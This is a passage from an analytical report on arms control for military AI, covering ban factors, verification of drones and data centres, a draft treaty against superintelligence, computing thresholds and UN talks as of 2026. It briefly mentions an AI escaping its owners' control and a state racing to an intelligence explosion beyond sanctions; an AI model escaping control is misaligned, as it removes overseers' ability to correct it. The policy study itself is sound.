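| Do armies already have it? | They resist a ban but may accept limits on use | |
| Does it cause unusual wounds? | Wounds that field hospitals can't treat help | Helps only by arousing the public |
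| Does it hit civilians and soldiers alike? | | Little help, because states disagree about which weapons do |
| Does it upset the balance of power? | Rulers try to ban it and nearly always fail | |
| Does the public object? | Helps | Helps, but does not decide the matter |
| Is the ban clear and narrow? | | Helps |
| Is there an earlier rule on similar weapons? | | Helps, unless the weapon has become more useful |
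| Are enough states committed? | | Essential, above all for states that make or use the weapon |

Watts considers effectiveness probably the most important feature and distinguishes two kinds. Some weapons can win a war, as nuclear weapons did against Japan. Others can hit enemies who were previously out of reach, as flamethrowers do with soldiers in bunkers. States have restricted incendiary weapons near civilians but still allow them against troops, despite the burns they cause. A drone that can finish its attack under jamming offers the same kind of access. Crootof found that most failed bans concerned weapons that were both extremely effective and impossible to replace. Chemical weapons are a partial exception, because nearly every state has given them up even though they have often worked in battle.

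These lists are better used as questions to ask than as a formula. Crootof's historical appendix covers nine kinds of weapon, which is very few for deriving eight factors, and the article does not weigh the factors against each other. One factor, "enough states are committed", nearly restates the result it is meant to explain. Watts concedes that politics, timing and even personalities may matter more than anything about the weapon.

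Crootof and Watts both expected a ban on autonomous weapons to fail, but for nearly opposite reasons. Crootof argued that such weapons had already proved uniquely effective at tasks like stopping missiles. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, argued that states were unwilling to sign anything soon, mainly because they were unsure how effective the weapons would be. The war in Ukraine has since removed much of that uncertainty by showing that many of the components work, which weakens Watts's reason but not Crootof's.

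Crootof also describes a dilemma in defining which machines a treaty covers. States will join more readily if it covers only very advanced machines, but then they can keep nearly everything they have or plan to build. If it covers simpler machines too, the states that rely on them will stay out.

### What states want and what they can keep to

Scharre and Lamberth combine the two lists into a simpler scheme. States first weigh a weapon's military value against its horror, which includes cruel wounds, danger to civilians and the risk of starting a war. Military value usually counts for more. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, but the states that have them consider them too useful to give up.

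Even a limit that states want can fail in practice. Scharre and Lamberth name four conditions that make one workable:

- The line is clear, as it was with "no gas".
- Armed forces can stay within the limit during a war.
- Each state can find out whether the others are complying.
- Few states have to agree.

The second condition is easy to overlook because a state that intends to comply can still break a rule by accident. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and both countries abandoned their restraint over bombing cities. A drone that mistakes a bus for an army lorry could likewise end a limit that both sides wanted to keep.

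Scharre and Lamberth find that an agreement's legal status has "little to no bearing" on its success. States broke binding treaties on gas, and they have kept to informal arrangements such as the Australia Group, whose members have restricted exports useful for chemical and biological weapons since 1985. On their account, states comply because they fear the other side will respond in kind. Their later article, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cites James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. When one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too, although democracies were somewhat slower to abandon a treaty they had ratified.

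Treaties can still be useful. Through a treaty, each side learns what the other expects, which is what two states in a stag hunt need. The finding about legal status also rests on examples, not on a comparison of similar limits with and without legal force. Governments may choose binding treaties for the hardest cases, which would make these treaties look weaker than they are.

States may be most willing to accept the kind of limit on autonomous weapons that is least likely to hold. Watts found that states sometimes agree to limit the use of a weapon they would refuse to ban. But Scharre and Lamberth found that complete bans survive war better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, such as those on submarines and bombers. One way around this is to ban a narrow class of weapon completely. The treaties on mines and cluster munitions did something similar by declaring a total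 ban and putting the exceptions into the definition of the weapon.

### What inspectors see besides cheating

Verification can be impossible even when both sides want an agreement. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections which reveal cheating can also reveal weaknesses. Suppose two states agree that every armed drone must wait for a person's approval. To confirm this, inspectors have to examine the drone's software, which also shows how the drone recognises a tank and therefore what camouflage would fool it. If the inspected state restricts access to protect that secret, its rival can't be sure that it is complying. Some weapons allow a level of access that satisfies both sides, but when there is no such level, the states go on arming even though both would be better off with a treaty.

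In which cases is the problem worst? Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, answer with two properties of a technology. One is how easily an observer can tell its military version from its civilian one. The other is how widely armed forces and the economy use it, because inspectors who look at a common technology learn about much more than the weapon in the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe applied these tests to 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time:

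| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Easy to tell from civilian versions** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles since about 1970 | Inspections are risky but often unnecessary: warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to tell from civilian versions** | Inspections are necessary but tolerable: nuclear technology | The "dead zone": drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology |

A technology can become easier to control, as long-range missiles did. In the 1960s the Soviet Union launched missiles and space rockets from the same sites. When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, it wanted to inspect both missile and space launch sites, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles were in buried silos while space rockets still used open pads, so American analysts could tell them apart and the United States stopped asking for inspections. Satellites became harder to control,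 because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989 ended without an agreement.

Only five cases fall in the dead zone, and one is motor vehicles, which states have had little reason to limit. The only treaty among the five is the Biological Weapons Convention, which did not stop the Soviet programme. These cases are thin evidence for a general rule, but the reasoning fits military AI well. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to stay in the dead zone and suggest limiting what states do with it, because actions are easier to observe than capabilities. Under such limits, though, nobody can respond to a violation until the damage has happened.

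### What counting agreements can show

Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 arms-control agreements from 1817 to 2021, listed in an Uppsala University database, into four groups by level of oversight. In the strictest group, an independent body verifies compliance. In the second, states report on themselves, in the third they can only consult one another, and in the fourth there is no oversight. The fourth group is the largest, with nearly 40 percent of the agreements. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

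The counts show that governments have often signed limits without any formal means of checking them, so a treaty on autonomous weapons without inspectors would not be unusual. They also show that the 1990s were exceptional, so the inspections of that decade are a poor guide to what negotiations normally produce.

The count can't show whether oversight makes a limit hold, because it doesn't record which agreements held. The laser ban and the Biological Weapons Convention both lack inspectors, with very different results. Compliance can also be visible under an agreement with "no oversight", as it was under the 1922 treaty, because battleships were easy to count. Inspections continued in the 2000s even though there were no new verified agreements. Chemical inspectors were busy throughout the decade, and American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases until 2009 under a treaty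 signed in 1991. The count also gives an agreement between two states the same weight as one among 193.

The sorting also calls for some caution because the study came out of a two-day research event in April 2026. It lists the SALT agreements of the 1970s among the achievements of independent inspection, although the two superpowers used their own satellites to monitor compliance.

Wan and colleagues explain the boom in verification by "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability". But they also say that the lasting systems arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to detect it, which sounds more like distrust. Vaynman's later work points to domestic politics. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), a summary of the book, the uncertainty that follows a change of leader or social unrest can open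 the way to agreements between enemies. The INF Treaty would fit this explanation, since it came two years after Mikhail Gorbachev took power, and a list of the weapons' features would not have predicted that timing.

### Scoring four possible limits

Scharre and Lamberth's six criteria are enough to compare four limits that states might put on military AI. In the table below, 5 means that a criterion strongly favours the limit holding, and 1 means that it strongly works against it. A weapon with little military value therefore scores high in the first row. The ban on blinding lasers is the reference case. The scores are judgements, and the table gives short reasons for them so that readers can substitute their own scores.

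| | Blinding lasers | All autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapons aimed at people | Machine control of nuclear launch | Self-improving AI for military use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low military value | 4: dazzling lasers do a similar job | 1: people are too slow to stop missiles | 2: armies keep missile defence but lose drones that hunt infantry under jamming | 4: hidden submarines can wait for orders | 1: may put a state generations ahead |
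| Horror | 4: lifelong blindness | 2: few object to shooting down missiles | 4: a machine picks whom to kill | 5: nuclear war by mistake | 3: grave, but nobody has seen it |
| Clear line | 4: "designed to blind", though dazzlers can blind at close range | 1: no agreed definition | 3: "people" is clear, but lorries carry people | 4: a person gives the order; warning software is a grey area | 1: AI already does much AI research |
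| Ability to comply | 5: an army just doesn't buy them | 1: jamming and speed rule out approval | 3: fewer emergencies, but software makes mistakes | 4: hard only if leaders may die first | 3: no battle pressure, but hard to separate from ordinary research |
| Ability to verify | 3: design and injuries give them away | 1: hidden in software | 1: hidden in software | 1: hidden in command systems | 2: data centres are visible, the work inside is not |
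| Few states needed | 2: cheap to make | 1: at least 30 countries had some by 2015 | 1: cheap drones are everywhere | 4: nine nuclear states | 5: two countries lead |
| **Average, all criteria equal** | **3.7** | **1.2** | **2.3** | **3.7** | **2.5** |
| **Average, military value counts for half** | **3.8** | **1.1** | **2.2** | **3.8** | **1.9** |

A limit on AI in nuclear launch does as well as the laser ban, even though it is almost impossible to verify. Scharre and Lamberth note that a rival could not observe restrictions on AI in nuclear command. But verification matters most when a rival's cheating would badly hurt a state, and cheating would do little harm to a country with missile submarines safely hidden at sea.

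A ban on all autonomous weapons ranks last under any reasonable weighting. A campaigner might give it 5 for horror, but that would raise its average only from 1.2 to 1.7. It scores low mainly because it includes missile defence, so states would have to give up more, the line between banned and permitted weapons would be less clear, and dozens of navies would be affected.

The order of the other two limits depends on how much weight military value gets. If all six criteria count equally, a limit on self-improving AI ranks slightly above one on weapons aimed at people, mainly because the United States and China could settle most of it between themselves. If military value counts for as much as the other five criteria together, the order reverses. Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important influence on whether states want a limit, and Watts thinks effectiveness probably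 matters most, so the second ranking is the better guide. Needing only two states to agree helps little if each thinks the technology could decide which of them dominates the other.

That ranking is fragile, though. If drones that hunt infantry by themselves turned out to win battles, the limit on weapons aimed at people would score 1 instead of 2 for military value. Its weighted average would then drop to 1.7, putting it behind the limit on self-improving AI again.

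A limit with a high score is likely to hold, but it may not change what armies do. A binding rule on nuclear launch would probably last but change little, at least for now, because states already have good reason to hold back. A ban on all autonomous weapons would change a lot if states obeyed it, but they probably wouldn't. Law is most likely to change what armies do when they want a weapon but could manage without it, as the American army could with the laser rifle it had already ordered. Of the four limits, the one on weapons aimed at people comes closest to meeting that condition.

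### Which scores a singularity would change

The scores describe December 2026, and AI that improved itself faster than people could follow would change most of them. It could also weaken the fear of retaliation that makes states comply with any limit. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, some arms-control treaties rested partly on rough equality and shared vulnerability. Those conditions may not exist in a race that might give one side a lasting monopoly.

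Military value would probably rise for everything in the table, including automatic nuclear launch if governments stopped trusting their submarines to stay hidden. Lowering the score for nuclear launch from 4 to 2 reduces that limit's weighted average from 3.8 to 2.8, which is still the highest of the four but no longer matches the laser ban's.

A singularity could weaken or strengthen people's horror at autonomous weapons. Crootof cites a paradox that Nicolas Marsh noticed in the campaign against killer robots. Campaigners object that machines can't make the ethical judgements people make, yet a ban limited to machines that reason as well as people would cover the very machines that might be able to make them. After a singularity, the objection about poor judgement would be much weaker, but the objection that no machine should decide to kill a person would remain. A machine that escaped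 its owners' control could also frighten governments more than any campaign has.

Legal limits would also become less clear. The rule "a person must decide" would still be easy to read, but it would mean little if the person could no longer understand the choices. Rules that name a particular technique would go out of date fastest. Scharre and Lamberth recommend that pre-emptive rules focus on a weapon's intended purpose, as the laser ban does, because negotiators are bad at predicting technical details.

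Verification would get harder if it relied on counting computers. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing power needed to reach a given standard on one image-recognition test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, a job that takes 16,000 chips today would take 1,000 in three years. If AI made methods improve four times as fast, that drop would take nine months, and treaty inspectors who monitored only the largest data centres would soon miss the work they were meant to detect. But better AI might help inspectors confirm how a weapon's software behaves without seeing the code, which would ease the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe.

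The number of states that have to agree could grow as powerful AI becomes cheap enough for more of them, or it could shrink to one. Japan offers a rough precedent for the second case. Its armies used guns in large numbers in the sixteenth century. After Tokugawa Ieyasu took control of the country in 1603 and ended its civil wars, his government moved the gunsmiths to one city, paid them whether they worked or not, and ordered at most about 300 guns a year for a country with half a million samurai. It never outlawed guns, but its control of production worked much like a legal limit. With no rival left to fear, the government could maintain this restraint for some 250 years. The restraint ended after American warships arrived in 1853 with guns that fired 64-pound shot, while Japan's coastal cannons fired eight-pound shot at most.

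## Choosing what to forbid and how to check it

Tokugawa Japan limited its guns by controlling the gunsmiths. A government that wants to limit military autonomy today could similarly control the companies and data centres that produce AI. It could also ban particular weapons, or allow them but require a person to approve each attack. Whether law could stop military autonomy from growing, the forecast's fourth proposition, depends on which of these a treaty covers and whether anyone can check compliance.

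### Three kinds of rule

After UN talks in Geneva in 2016, the ethicist Wendell Wallach proposed in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that a designated soldier should have to authorise each attack as it happens. Giving the order in advance would not be enough, nor would supervising a weapon that can fire by itself. Nearly every state at the talks had adopted the phrase "meaningful human control", but under some definitions a commander who chose the target before launch had already exercised such control.

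Even the strict rule would forbid automating only the decision to attack. In the supply lorry strike scored earlier, an army could obey the rule and automate everything else. The automated share would rise from 40 to 65 percent when weighted by consequence, and from 76 to 99.7 percent when weighted by time.

The rule could also cover more than its supporters intend. Wallach imagines a walking robot carrying explosives to a military outpost that becomes a makeshift hospital while the robot is on its way. A strict rule would require somebody to recheck the target before the robot explodes, but it would also apply to many cruise missiles, which armies can hardly redirect after launch. States that own such missiles would insist on a definition that excludes those weapons.

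After a singularity, armies could still obey a rule requiring a person to approve each attack, perhaps too easily. At 20 seconds per approval, seven officers working eight-hour shifts could approve 10,000 attacks a day. At ten minutes per approval, the same number of attacks would require more than 200 officers. To remain effective with very fast AI, the rule would therefore also need to limit how many attacks one person may approve.

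Wallach preferred a broad ban with exceptions. States would first agree on the principle that machines should not make life-and-death decisions about people, and then exempt weapons such as missile defences. Any state that wanted a further exemption would have to show that it could control the weapon and accept responsibility for it. This approach suits a period of rapid invention, because a new weapon would be illegal until states exempted it. But it starts by banning nearly all autonomous weapons, and states are least likely to accept a ban that broad.

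A narrower ban would be easier to agree on but would leave more military autonomy free to grow. A ban covering only weapons that target people would stop drones that hunt infantry, but it might let strikes on lorries become fully automatic, even though a lorry has a driver.

Limits on AI development are aimed at the singularity, but they would do little to restrict drones, because software that can recognise a lorry and steer towards it already exists.

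| | A person approves each attack | Ban on weapons that target people | Limit on AI development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Would halt** | Machines deciding to attack | Drones that hunt infantry | More capable general AI and, if it works, a singularity |
| **Would leave growing** | Navigation, target lists, campaign planning | Attacks on vehicles and equipment, missile defence, planning | Use of existing AI in any weapon |
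| **After a singularity** | Applies, but approval may mean little | Applies, but new weapons may fall outside the definition | Has already failed |

A legislator who wants people to keep deciding on attacks, and also wants to prevent a singularity, therefore needs two different laws.

### One drone before and after an update

The software in a remotely operated drone with automatic terminal guidance might mark possible lorries on the operator's screen. The operator taps one, and the drone steers itself onto it. A programmer could make the drone autonomous just by letting the software choose the most likely lorry instead of waiting for the tap. The camera, chip, motors and warhead would stay the same. Wallach notes that an army could remove such code before an inspection and put it back afterwards.

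Inspectors enforcing the INF Treaty had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They did it by measuring the neutrons that the warheads gave off, as Fujimoto and Benz recount. No comparable measurement exists for AI. Researchers are trying to work out how neural networks reach their results, but their methods can't yet produce evidence that experts on both sides would accept.

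Inspectors can't examine every weapon, so they also rely on surprise and random sampling. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes short-notice visits, which leave little time to hide evidence, and random samples, which stop a state from showing only its legal weapons. The samples can be small. If 5 percent of an army's drones carry forbidden software, and inspectors can recognise it, checking 45 drones gives them a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 1 percent carry it, they have to check 230 for the same chance.

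For drones, though, an inspection's result is valid only for the day of the visit. Scharre and Lamberth note that a state could update the software after the inspectors left, far faster than it could build missiles. Continuously monitoring the software or building the permitted functions into the hardware might one day solve this. Until then, they consider inspections a weak way to check compliance.

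### Records, investigations and limits on hardware

Instead of inspecting weapons in advance, states could keep proof of how they used them. For each attack, the control station would store the image the operator saw, the time and the order to fire. The army would keep this record secret but give its rival a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the record. If anyone changed the record, the code would no longer match. After a disputed strike, the army would hand over the record for that strike, and the rival could check it against the fingerprint. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a related method for data centres, in which chips sign certificates showing which model produced which output.

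Such a record could show that somebody had altered the evidence, but not that a person had made the decision. An army could let software give the approval, and a careless approval would leave the same signature as a careful one. A drone whose link is jammed can't send back its last images, and the impact usually destroys its memory. An army could also leave some drones out of the system, and a strike without a record would look suspicious only if the victim could prove who had carried it out.

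The recording device could instead sit on the drone's AI chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that an army could switch off a device that only reports, and break its commitment at any moment. The arrangement might still last if both sides wanted it and each could do the same in response. A device that blocked forbidden software would give a stronger guarantee, but the idea is still speculative. An army would also have to be sure that its enemy could not trigger the block during a battle.

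A treaty could also provide for investigations after suspicious attacks. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request an inspection of another member at short notice, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests the same for data centres. Investigating a drone strike would be harder because, as Wallach points out, armies would probably hide their use of autonomous targeting. Even a recording that shows no radio signal at the moment of impact would not prove that the drone chose its own target, because an operator may have chosen it just before the link failed.

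Limits on hardware avoid the question of whether a person or a machine chose the target. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of self-targeting drones could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile, including those without nuclear warheads, because observers could see the missile but not what was inside it.

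This rule is the easiest of these to check, but it would require countries to give up the most. Ukraine, which relies on drones for nearly all its battlefield strikes, would have to give up piloted ones too. A treaty could instead ban only chips powerful enough to recognise targets. That would also remove automatic terminal guidance, and inspectors would have to open the drones to look for chips much like those in phones and cameras.

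Scharre and Lamberth also suggest rules on behaviour that outsiders can observe, such as how uncrewed warships must act near other ships. A software update could change that behaviour overnight, but crews on nearby ships would see the violation.

### Watching chips and data centres

Limits on AI development need a different kind of inspection, because nobody can count copies of an algorithm. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, concludes that export controls on algorithms would be hard to enforce. It suggests controlling AI chips, the equipment that makes them or the cloud services that rent them out. Scharre and Lamberth cite a precedent from 2020, when the United States cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips made in Taiwan. It could do this because the Taiwanese factories used American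 equipment.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides the work into three tasks: finding the computers, confirming that known computers are not running a large training run, and confirming that tests of a model are genuine. Signed certificates could help with known computers, but they would not cover a data centre that a state has not declared. Chips that block forbidden work could help there, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that making them tamper-proof faces major technical challenges. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would combine several checks, as chemical inspectors do, including usage records from cloud companies and surprise visits to suspected sites.

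A rule could also limit how much computing power companies use for research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job their chips run and let auditors check the logs. In their example, the share of computing power that goes to making AI more capable falls from 66 to 20 percent. They argue that their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, but that further measures could keep the error to about 6 percent.

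A cut of that size would slow research without stopping it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the computing power available for research. If labour stayed the same, cutting compute from 66 to 20 percent would reduce progress to about 58 percent of its former pace. A 2.7-fold increase in research labour, which AI might supply, would cancel the effect. This is only one model, but it shows why auditors would also have to count the computing power that AI researchers use.

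### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Draft treaties on advanced AI go back at least to 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* adapted principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, published the full text of a draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under this draft, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt that might last decades.

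The draft sorts training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use:

- Above 10^24 operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), training is forbidden.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train a model without permission.

Models that already exist could stay in use, but nobody could train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

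A limit on unmonitored chips backs up the limits on training. Within 120 days, governments would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared sites that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed they would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, two years for 10^24 and two centuries for 10^26. Anyone cheating with one hidden cluster just under the limit would therefore progress very slowly, at least with the methods of 2025.

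Better methods would gradually undo this protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about two years' worth of this progress at once. The draft therefore also bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could monitor compliance through interviews, intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers.

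The research ban is probably the hardest part to enforce. A data centre needs a building and a power supply, while a better training method may fit in a few pages of notes. A government could also employ its researchers on permitted work, such as self-driving cars, and learn much that it could later use for forbidden work.

The draft is better designed for speed than most treaties. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could immediately tighten the limits for up to 30 days. Keeping the tighter limits longer would require approval from a council that initially consists of the United States and China, either of which could veto the extension. Members would first use diplomacy and sanctions against violators and states outside the agreement, and could then disrupt the project itself.

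Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their treaty the world would give up some benefits of AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and governments could misuse the monitoring. They also concede that there is no political will for the treaty yet, and propose reaching it in stages. They still reject more limited pauses. A pause by the United States alone would last only until the nearest Chinese company caught up, which they estimate would take about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another country would catch up within a couple of years.

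The draft treaty's limits on training and chips would not require a person to approve an attack. An army could keep putting existing AI into its drones and planning staffs, so military autonomy could rise for years even if the treaty prevented a singularity.

### Do computing thresholds still work?

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. These included models that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). California and New York both use 10^26 as a threshold in their AI laws. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, also reports Kaplan's view that a company could stay at the frontier without crossing that threshold in any single training run.

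IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said relying on the training threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes the company trains its models more efficiently.

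The disclosure is strong evidence against a threshold of 10^26 operations, but much weaker evidence against one of 10^24. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall below the first threshold but be 50 times over the second. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the news "really bad" for treaties that rely on monitoring computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing power the dangerous abilities require. The disclosure covered only "most" of Anthropic's models, so the strongest ones may have used more than 10^26 operations.

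Any fixed threshold will still go out of date. If the number of operations needed to train a model with a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^24 in a little over four years. A 16-chip cluster that would now need two centuries to train it could then do so in two years. A threshold can delay such models, but a treaty has to keep lowering it or slow the research that makes training more efficient.

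Downloadable models are a separate problem, because nobody can recall them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best models companies offer to the public. An army with its own computers can copy such a model, cut it off from the internet and adapt it to military work. The draft treaty's limit of 10^23 operations on further training would prevent large improvements but not modest ones. If the gap persists, governments that wait for a dangerous model to appear will have about three months to act before anyone can download an equally capable one.

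A treaty could limit what a model can do instead of how much computing it took. Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Kaplan objected that such a limit could stop the wrong model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but also scored lower on Anthropic's index of ability, 137 against 149. A company could also make its loss look higher at almost no cost, since customers don't pay for a low loss. Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of the finished model and the share of AI research that AI does.

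These tests suit companies better than armies. A company that pretends its model is weak may lose customers, a risk that a secret military laboratory doesn't face. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit abilities, but they chose to limit computing power instead because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk staff have. A government would be much less willing to give a rival's inspectors such access to a weapons laboratory.

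Total computing power remains easier to see than any single training run. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A state might hide one small run, but it would struggle to hide the thousands of experiments that make small runs so effective. However, it could copy other people's results instead.

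### When cheating pays

Inspections will miss some violations, but a treaty can still deter cheating. Suppose that, compared with obeying the rule, a state gains *G* if it cheats undetected and loses *L* if it is caught. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* on average. When *p* exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*), this value is negative and the state does better by obeying.

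| Gain if undetected (*G*) | Loss if caught (*L*) | Chance of detection above which obeying pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 6 | 40% |
| 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 40 | 6 | 87% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 98% |

Detection deters cheating only if punishment follows. If other states punish only half of the violations they detect, and unpunished violators keep their gains, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from the 40 percent in the first row to 80 percent. False accusations also weaken a treaty, because a state that might be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state 10 percent of the time, the chance of detection needed rises from 40 to 46 percent.

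Repeated use of forbidden autonomous weapons can be easier to detect than the difficulty of inspecting them suggests, because an army that uses them throughout a war risks exposure with every strike. If each strike independently has a 1 percent chance of leaving proof, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of 100 strikes will do so. Records and investigations might therefore deter routine cheating, but they would not deter a state from switching on forbidden software once, in a surprise attack that it expected to decide the war.

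Secret AI development is the worst case because, as Shulman and Armstrong feared, a state that went through an intelligence explosion first might be strong enough to ignore sanctions. *L* would then fall towards zero, and only near-certain detection would deter a cheat. Inspectors would also have to find the project before it succeeded, because afterwards they could do nothing about it.

Faster research makes this even harder. Suppose inspectors have a 10 percent chance each month of finding a secret project. If the project takes a year, they have a 72 percent chance of finding it in time, well above the 40 percent needed to deter cheating in the first row. If AI cuts the project to three months, their chance drops to 27 percent, and cheating becomes worthwhile. To get back to 40 percent, inspectors would need a 16 percent chance each month. If success would also make the cheat almost immune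 to punishment, as in the last row, they would need a 71 percent chance each month.

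## Placing the law as it stood in December 2026

In December 2026 there was no treaty on autonomous weapons. The general laws of war bind every army and restrict what its machines may attack, but they don't require a person to make the decision to attack. The forecast's condition, "unless law stops it", was therefore still almost entirely unmet for the United States, Russia and China.

### What already binds armies

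The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, limit where and how an army may use an autonomous weapon. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions, such as checking the target. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out these rules. The United States never ratified it, but distinction and proportionality bind all states as customary law, which comes from what states consistently do and accept as a duty.

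If a drone confuses buses with troop carriers, an army may not send it into a busy town, but might lawfully use it over a stretch of front that civilians have left. Proportionality is harder to hand over to a machine, because the value of a target can change within hours. Destroying a bridge as an enemy column approaches might justify some risk to people living nearby. Once the column has turned back, the same risk may be illegal, even though the bridge looks the same on camera.

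Article 36 of the protocol requires members that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Each state does its own review and need not publish the result. The Pentagon also reviews its weapons, under its own rules. Nobody has settled when a software update turns an old weapon into a new one. France and the United States both listed the review of modified systems as unresolved in September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. If AI rewrote a drone's software every week, an army would have to review the drone every week or use weapons that nobody had checked.

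### Are the existing rules enough?

Russia told the same meeting that the laws of war fully cover weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing case for new bans. It wants each state to decide for itself how people should control such weapons. This position has some merit, because general rules don't go out of date when the technology changes, and a ban could leave an army with a less accurate weapon than the one it gave up.

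According to Jurist, a legal news service, most governments at the November conference held that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. One difficulty is that a war crime generally requires intent or knowledge. If a machine kills civilians through an error nobody foresaw, a court may have no one to convict, even if the state owes compensation.

The existing rules have another weakness, which matters more for the forecast: they restrict machines largely because machines make mistakes, so they restrict them less as mistakes become rarer. Suppose people choose the wrong target in 5 percent of attacks and software in 10 percent. The duty to take precautions then favours leaving the choice to people. If better AI cuts the software's rate to 1 percent, the same duty favours the software, and a commander who insists on choosing targets by hand may have to explain why.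 After a singularity, the laws of war could therefore push armies towards more autonomy. Only a rule that a person must decide, however accurate the machine, would counter that pressure.

### Thirteen years of talks

Members of the CCW agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. They have met on the subject every year since 2014 and upgraded the talks to a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2017 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In 2023 they asked the group to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". That wording let governments work on the same text whether they wanted a treaty or opposed one.

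The group met for 30 days over the next three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch. In September 2025, 42 countries declared his draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The convention could manage little else. Its members' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, because delegates skipped the general debate and went straight to adopting the final report.

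### What the experts agreed in September

On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its report by consensus. The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a set of weapons and other components that together can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

Small changes in the definition's wording affect which weapons it covers. A version from November 2024 covered systems that "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. That might have included a drone that identified a lorry by itself and attacked it after a person selected it. The 2026 wording requires the machine to identify, select and engage the target, so it probably excludes most of the self-steering drones in Ukraine, whose operators still select the target.

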